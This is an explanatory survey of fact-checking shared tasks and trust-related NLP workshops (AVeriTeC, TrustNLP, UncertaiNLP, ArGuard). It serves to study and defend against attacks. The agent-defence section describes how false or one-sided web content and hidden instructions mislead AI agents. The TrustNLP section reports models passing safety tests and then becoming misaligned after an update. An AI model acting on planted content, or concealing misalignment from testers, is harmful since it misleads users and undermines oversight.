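To build a more realistic test, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims for *AVeriTeC* that 50 fact-checking organizations had already investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions and answered them from web pages that existed before the claim was made. They could also choose a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". For example, the US politician Morgan Griffith claimed in 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators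 chose the fourth verdict because the answers showed that emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

The competition at EMNLP 2024 in Miami used the dataset, with 1,215 new test claims. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues also supplied about 955 web documents per claim, so that teams did not have to pay for a search engine (*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2024). Each system returned a verdict on the claim, with question-answer pairs as evidence. A program matched up to ten of these pairs with the annotators' own and measured how similar the wording was. A claim scored a point if the similarity was at least 0.25 and the verdict was right, and zero otherwise.

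Of the 21 teams, 18 beat the baseline's 11%. The winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63% using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write questions, answer them and give the verdict. The runner-up, HUMANE, scored 57% with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test differs too much from the 2018 one to compare TUDA_MAI's score with that year's similar winning score.

Real claims don't have the clues that FEVER's annotators left when they negated sentences, but they can have others. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* tested RoBERTa on two other datasets of real claims and found that the model did better when given only the claim than when given extra text as well, though that text was not proper evidence. AVeriTeC also has an obvious shortcut, which is to guess that a claim is refuted. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims they suspect are false, and about 64% of the test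 claims were refuted.

Results on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims are the best evidence that systems need more than the claim itself. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that without evidence, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 53.2% of them, fewer than the 61% it would have got right by always answering "refuted". InFact, TUDA_MAI's system, used the same model with evidence and reached 72.4%, a large improvement but only about 11 points better than always answering "refuted".

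The less common verdicts remained very hard to predict. TUDA_MAI scored 73% on refuted claims, 19% on those with conflicting evidence and 12% on those with too little evidence. Another team, Papelo, stopped its system from giving either of the rare verdicts because its language model predicted them too often. That can raise a score, but a fact-checker using the system could not tell from its verdicts when evidence was conflicting or insufficient.

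The automatic check on evidence was also weak. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked the teams to rate a sample of each other's evidence by hand, and the ratings barely correlated with the automatic similarity scores. One system's evidence contradicted the annotators' figures but scored well because the wording was similar, while other evidence supported the right conclusion in different words and scored badly. Both methods ranked the teams in much the same order, so the competition is a more reliable guide to which systems were best than to how often they were right.

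By mistake, the document collection for the new claims included some documents published after the claims, including the human fact-checks themselves. TUDA_MAI scored 64% on the new claims and 61% on the 1,000 older ones, which the mistake did not affect. The organizers later released a corrected collection.

### Smaller models, then images

Many of the best systems in 2024 relied on large commercial models, which small fact-checking organizations may not be able to afford. The organizers therefore limited the 2025 competition, held with the ACL conference in Vienna, to open-weight models and a fixed computing budget. The system papers in *Proceedings of the Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2025) include HUMANE's "HerO 2 for Efficient Fact Verification" and a paper by Herbert Ullrich and Jan Drchal on a design for fact-checking on an organization's own computers.

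AVeriTeC's annotators had left out any claim that depended on an image. The 2026 competition, AVerImaTeC, covered claims that combine images and text, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Rui Cao, Yulong Chen, Zhenyun Deng, Michael Schlichtkrull and Andreas Vlachos wrote the task paper in *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026). Ullrich and Drchal had papers in all three competitions from 2024 to 2026, as did the researchers behind HUMANE.

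The ninth workshop met in Rabat on 28 March 2026. EACL's *Workshops* (2026) lists 13 organizers, including four of the five founders: Cocarascu, Mittal, Thorne and Vlachos. The organizers would have had to meet ACL's September deadline to hold a tenth edition at one of the 2027 conferences.

### Fact-checking as a defence for AI agents

FEVER's founders were thinking mainly of false information that misleads people. Michael Schlichtkrull of Queen Mary University of London, who helps to organize the workshop, argues that false information is also a security problem for AI agents, which search the web and act on what they find. Security researchers have mostly studied hidden instructions in web pages that tell an agent to do something its user did not ask for. In his EMNLP 2025 paper *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) points out that an attacker can also mislead an agent by giving it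 false or one-sided information. A filter that looks for hidden commands will not catch this, because the page contains none.

Schlichtkrull's proposed defence is close to what entrants in FEVER's competitions already build. An agent would choose which claims to check, look for other evidence, consider how reliable the source is, decide what to believe and explain the decision to its user. Checking everything would be slow and expensive, so the 2025 competition's work on efficiency is useful here too. Agents also have an advantage over the competition entrants, because false claims often recur and an agent can look up an existing fact-check, which counts as cheating in the competitions.

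Schlichtkrull tested whether such checks would help by giving 19 language models 60 misleading documents and asking them whether to include each one in a summary for a user. On average, the models accepted 89% of the documents. When they also received a sentence refuting the document and a warning about its source, no model accepted more than 32%, and eight accepted none.

This is good evidence that models from 2025 and earlier would use a correct fact-check if they had one. It is weaker evidence that agents could protect themselves, because the models were given the refutations and warnings. Based on the 2024 competition, Schlichtkrull estimates that the best automatic systems are 60–65% accurate on real claims. All 60 documents were also misleading, so the experiment could not measure how often a warned model would reject a page that was not misleading.

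An attacker could also plant false evidence for the fact-checker to find or, as the breakers did in 2019, write claims designed to fool it. For these reasons, Schlichtkrull advises caution about letting agents take risky actions, such as making payments, even when the agents check what they read.

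## Workshops on trustworthy language models

TrustNLP, the workshop whose name best fits this subject, has never met at EMNLP. According to *From Interpretability to Control*, a review by its organizers (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the workshop began online with NAACL in 2021 and returned to that conference in Seattle (2022), Mexico City (2024) and Albuquerque (2025). The other two editions were at ACL, in Toronto (2023) and San Diego (4 July 2026). EMNLP has hosted workshops on parts of this subject. The two most relevant to AI safety are UncertaiNLP, on uncertainty in language and in models, and ArabicNLP, whose 2026 competition ArGuard covered hateful memes and harmful prompts.

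### TrustNLP

TrustNLP is the closest thing NLP has to a general safety workshop. Its 2026 call for papers, *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*, lists privacy, fairness, hallucination, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and unlearning (making a model forget particular data). It cites the spread of agents that write code and browse the web as a reason this work matters more than before.

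Seven of the 13 organizers named in the call work at least partly for Amazon, two work for Meta and one for the bank Capital One. The same three companies sponsored the workshop. Reviewers don't see authors' names, which limits favouritism towards particular papers, but the organizers still choose the topics and speakers. One organizer, Christos Christodoulopoulos, helped found FEVER and now works for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

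TrustNLP's *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* lists three speakers for 2025, two of them from AI laboratories. Eric Wallace of OpenAI works on making models secure and private, and Mor Geva of Google and Tel Aviv University studies how models work internally. Niloofar Mireshghallah, then at the University of Washington, researches privacy.

For their review, Gupta and colleagues sorted all 144 papers in the proceedings by topic. One researcher and two language models each labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and that researcher settled any disagreements. A paper could have several labels.

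| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The organizers conclude that the workshop's topics follow new AI capabilities. The 2023 edition was the first after the release of ChatGPT, and three topics rose to six papers each. But the workshop also grew from 8 papers to 28 that year, and a topic can easily be missing from eight papers by chance. The rise in explainability from 2 papers to 13 in 2026 is harder to explain by the workshop's growth. Many of the new papers examine or alter a model's internal workings, which is also the subject of BlackboxNLP at EMNLP.

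Gupta and colleagues describe several recent papers on the limits of safety testing. Bakman and colleagues proved that testing a model only from the outside cannot guarantee that it will stay safe after its developer updates it. A model can pass every test and then become badly misaligned after a single harmless-looking training step. Bugaud found that open-weight models' compliance rates ranged from 15% for human trafficking to 86% for surveillance design, so an average across areas would be misleading. In a 2025 study of agents, Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor found that models called software tools less reliably when more tools were available.

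The review also compares TrustNLP with the main programmes of EMNLP, NAACL, EACL and the ACL conference. The researchers found 2,169 papers with words such as "bias" or "jailbreak" in their titles and used a language model to sort them into the same six topics. The mix of topics was similar to TrustNLP's, so someone who attends only EMNLP can expect to find the same subjects there, spread across a much larger programme. The comparison cannot show how much of each conference is about trust, because it left out papers without any of the chosen words in their titles.

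### UncertaiNLP

UncertaiNLP first met at EACL in Malta in March 2024. Its second edition took place at EMNLP in Suzhou on 9 November 2025 and accepted 27 of 50 submissions. The organizers scheduled the third for 29 October 2026 in Budapest, the same day as WOAH.

The ten organizers in 2025 were Wilker Aziz and Bryan Eikema (University of Amsterdam), Jonathan Berant (Tel Aviv University and Google DeepMind), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe (UCLouvain), Barbara Plank (LMU Munich and the IT University of Copenhagen), Artem Shelmanov (MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi), Swabha Swayamdipta (University of Southern California), Jörg Tiedemann and Raúl Vázquez (University of Helsinki), and Chrysoula Zerva (Instituto de Telecomunicações, Portugal). All ten stayed on for 2026, and Artem Vazhentsev of MBZUAI joined them. Only Berant lists a company affiliation, so the group is much more academic than TrustNLP's.

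The proceedings volume UncertaiNLP (2025) argues that most NLP research still treats ambiguity as something a system must resolve, although people often use language that has more than one reasonable reading. It calls for systems to represent both this uncertainty and the uncertainty that comes from the model itself. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric, meaning it is part of the situation, and the second epistemic, meaning more knowledge would reduce it.

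Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich argued in a keynote in Suzhou that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is hard to apply to language models. Suppose a user asks who won the cup last year without naming a sport. More training data wouldn't help the model identify which cup the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the model could remove it by asking which sport the user has in mind.

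### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. A well-calibrated model would have got about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who relies on its answers will get three times as many errors as expected.

An average over all of a model's answers can hide the problem. In the table, the same model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 80 of them right.

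| Confidence | Answers | Expected right | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | 20 points overconfident |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 80 | 20 points underconfident |
| All answers | 200 | 150 | 150 | none |

Over all 200 answers, the model's average confidence matches its accuracy, at 75%, because overconfidence in one group of answers cancels underconfidence in the other. To avoid this canceling, researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence, measure the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error. In this example, it is ½ × 20 + ½ × 20, or 20 points.

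Good calibration alone doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right on 75% of questions and reports 75% confidence every time has no calibration error, but its users can't tell which answers to check. To help them, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A system can then decline to answer when its confidence is low. Several of the 2025 papers study this approach, including one on medical questions.

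Gal Yona of Google Research spoke in Suzhou about a related property, whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. Suppose a model states a date without hedging, but gives that date in only four of ten attempts at the same question. Its wording is too decisive, even if the date is right. The model could fix this by hedging, without learning new facts.

### Can a model report its own confidence?

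*Read Your Own Mind*, a paper by Jakub Podolak and Rajeev Verma in the 2025 UncertaiNLP proceedings, tests whether you can find out how confident a chatbot is by asking it. Podolak and Verma gave questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and had it state its confidence after each answer. For comparison, they sampled many answers to the same question and measured how much their meanings varied, a method known as semantic entropy. By this measure, the model is confident if nearly all its answers agree, whatever confidence it states.

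The model was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence as a number, while semantic entropy remained reliable. When Podolak and Verma made the model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, its stated confidence became much more informative, even on simple factual questions that don't normally need reasoning. A second model that read only the reasoning could largely reconstruct the first model's confidence.

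The last result suggests that the model's confidence reflected how well the alternative answers in its written reasoning held up, which any reader could judge, rather than a private sense of what it knew. If so, there is little reason to trust a confidence figure from a model that hasn't reasoned first. The experiment used one model from early 2025, so it doesn't show how far the result applies to current models.

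For 2026, UncertaiNLP added a competition called SHROOM-Visions, announced in *The 3rd Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP @ EMNLP 2026*. Systems read what a model wrote about an image and mark the exact words that are hallucinated. If the image shows a dog on a sofa and the model describes a dog and a cat, the system should mark only the mention of the cat. The texts are in Chinese, English, French and Italian.

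### ArGuard: memes and prompts in Arabic

ArGuard was a shared task at ArabicNLP 2026, a meeting held with EMNLP in Budapest. Its eight organizers came from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, Hamad Bin Khalifa University, Northwestern University in Qatar and the French company APAVI.AI. The year before, five of them had worked on a similar competition that covered hate in Arabic text and memes, but not prompts. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues describe it in *MAHED Shared Task*.

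*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks with two subtasks each. Of the 58 teams that registered, 35 took part in the final evaluation. On the meme track, systems received an image and the text in it. They first had to decide whether the meme was hateful, meaning that it attacked people for a protected characteristic such as religion, gender or disability. An offensive meme with no such target counted as not hateful. Systems then chose from ten finer labels, including mocking, dehumanization, humor and sarcasm. On the prompt track, systems had to decide whether a prompt was safe for a language model to answer, and assign prompts to one of seven categories of harm.

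The meme data contained 5,000 memes from social media, with 500 held back for testing. Trained native speakers labelled them and agreed closely on whether a meme was hateful (0.91 out of 1), but less on the types of hate (0.75). The prompt track had about 27,000 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and five regional dialects.

The organizers ranked systems by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

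| Subtask | Classes | Baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the meme hateful? | 2 | 0.678 | 0.823 |
| Finer meme labels | 10 | 0.295 | 0.419 |
| Is the prompt safe? | 2 | 0.592 | 0.984 |
| Category of harm | 7 | 0.687 | 0.790 |

The low score on finer meme labels is partly a result of this scoring. A tenth of each team's score depended on the label "exclusion", which only three of the 500 test memes and 14 of the training memes had.

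Some systems that read only a meme's text were better at detecting whether it was hateful than many that also used the image, and two teams found that adding image features made their results worse. But the three best systems all adapted Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text together. The winner, iMak AI Lab, combined 18 such models with four text-only ones, and its image-and-text models scored eight points higher than its text-only models. Most of the remaining errors came from confusing hateful mockery with harmless sarcasm, a distinction that depends on who the target is.

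The data gives reasons to doubt that the score of 0.984 for detecting unsafe prompts means the problem is nearly solved. The training prompts all came from one collection, and about 80% of them were unsafe. About three quarters of the test prompts came from another collection, AraSafe, and according to the organizers, 49% of the whole test set was unsafe. A detector biased toward the unsafe label by its training data would raise many false alarms. AK_QMUL, one of two teams that tied for first place, noticed that the training data had very few safe prompts in formal Arabic and added some from AraSafe. This was a sensible correction, but it also meant the detector was trained on prompts from the main source of the test, so its score on prompts from an unfamiliar source could well be lower.

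The labels have problems too. The two collections used different categories, so when the organizers merged them, they relabelled AraSafe's "illegal activities" as "bullying" and its "explicit content" as "harassment". Alam and colleagues acknowledge that some matches were inexact and think they affected only a small number of test items. The number may be larger, because they relabelled 476 AraSafe prompts as bullying and the test for categories of harm had 908 bullying prompts. If all 476 were in that test, they made up over half of its bullying class.

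### How judging a prompt differs from judging a post

A moderator judging a post considers its content and whom it might hurt. The harm is in the text, or in the text and image together. The harm from a prompt usually lies in the model's possible reply, so whoever judges the prompt has to consider what the user is trying to do and what an answer would make possible.

In one of ArGuard's example prompts, a user asks how to send a colleague threatening messages anonymously. The prompt is polite, so a detector trained on abusive posts might well miss it, but a helpful answer would assist with intimidation. In another, someone who was touched on a crowded bus asks whether that counts as harassment. This prompt describes sexual touching but is safe to answer, and a refusal would deny help to a possible victim. Systems also had to handle disguised requests, according to ArGuard's page, *ArabicNLP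 2026 Shared Task*.

Labelling a prompt unsafe also doesn't determine how the model should respond. In a third example, a person wishes someone would push them in front of a car and asks where to find somebody who would. ArGuard labels this "unsafe", as it does the threatening messages. But this user is at risk and needs a supportive reply, while the threatening messages call for a refusal. The competition tested only the classification, so its scores don't measure how well a chatbot would respond to either user.

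### Smaller workshops at EMNLP

The workshop on privacy in NLP held its second edition online at EMNLP 2020. It has since left EMNLP, and its seventh edition was at ACL 2026, where the topics included attacks that extract memorized training data, according to RC Trust's *Where language models meet their blind spots*.

The NLP for Positive Impact workshop, which covers uses of language technology that benefit society, met at EMNLP in Abu Dhabi in 2022 and in Miami in 2024.

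GenBench met at EMNLP in Singapore in 2023 and in Miami in 2024. It focused on generalization, or how well models perform on data unlike their training data. ArGuard's teams had difficulty with this on prompts from a second source.

The *4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (NLPerspectives) took place in Suzhou on 8 November 2025, the day before UncertaiNLP. Its researchers treat disagreement among annotators as information and keep each person's label, whereas most datasets record only the majority label.
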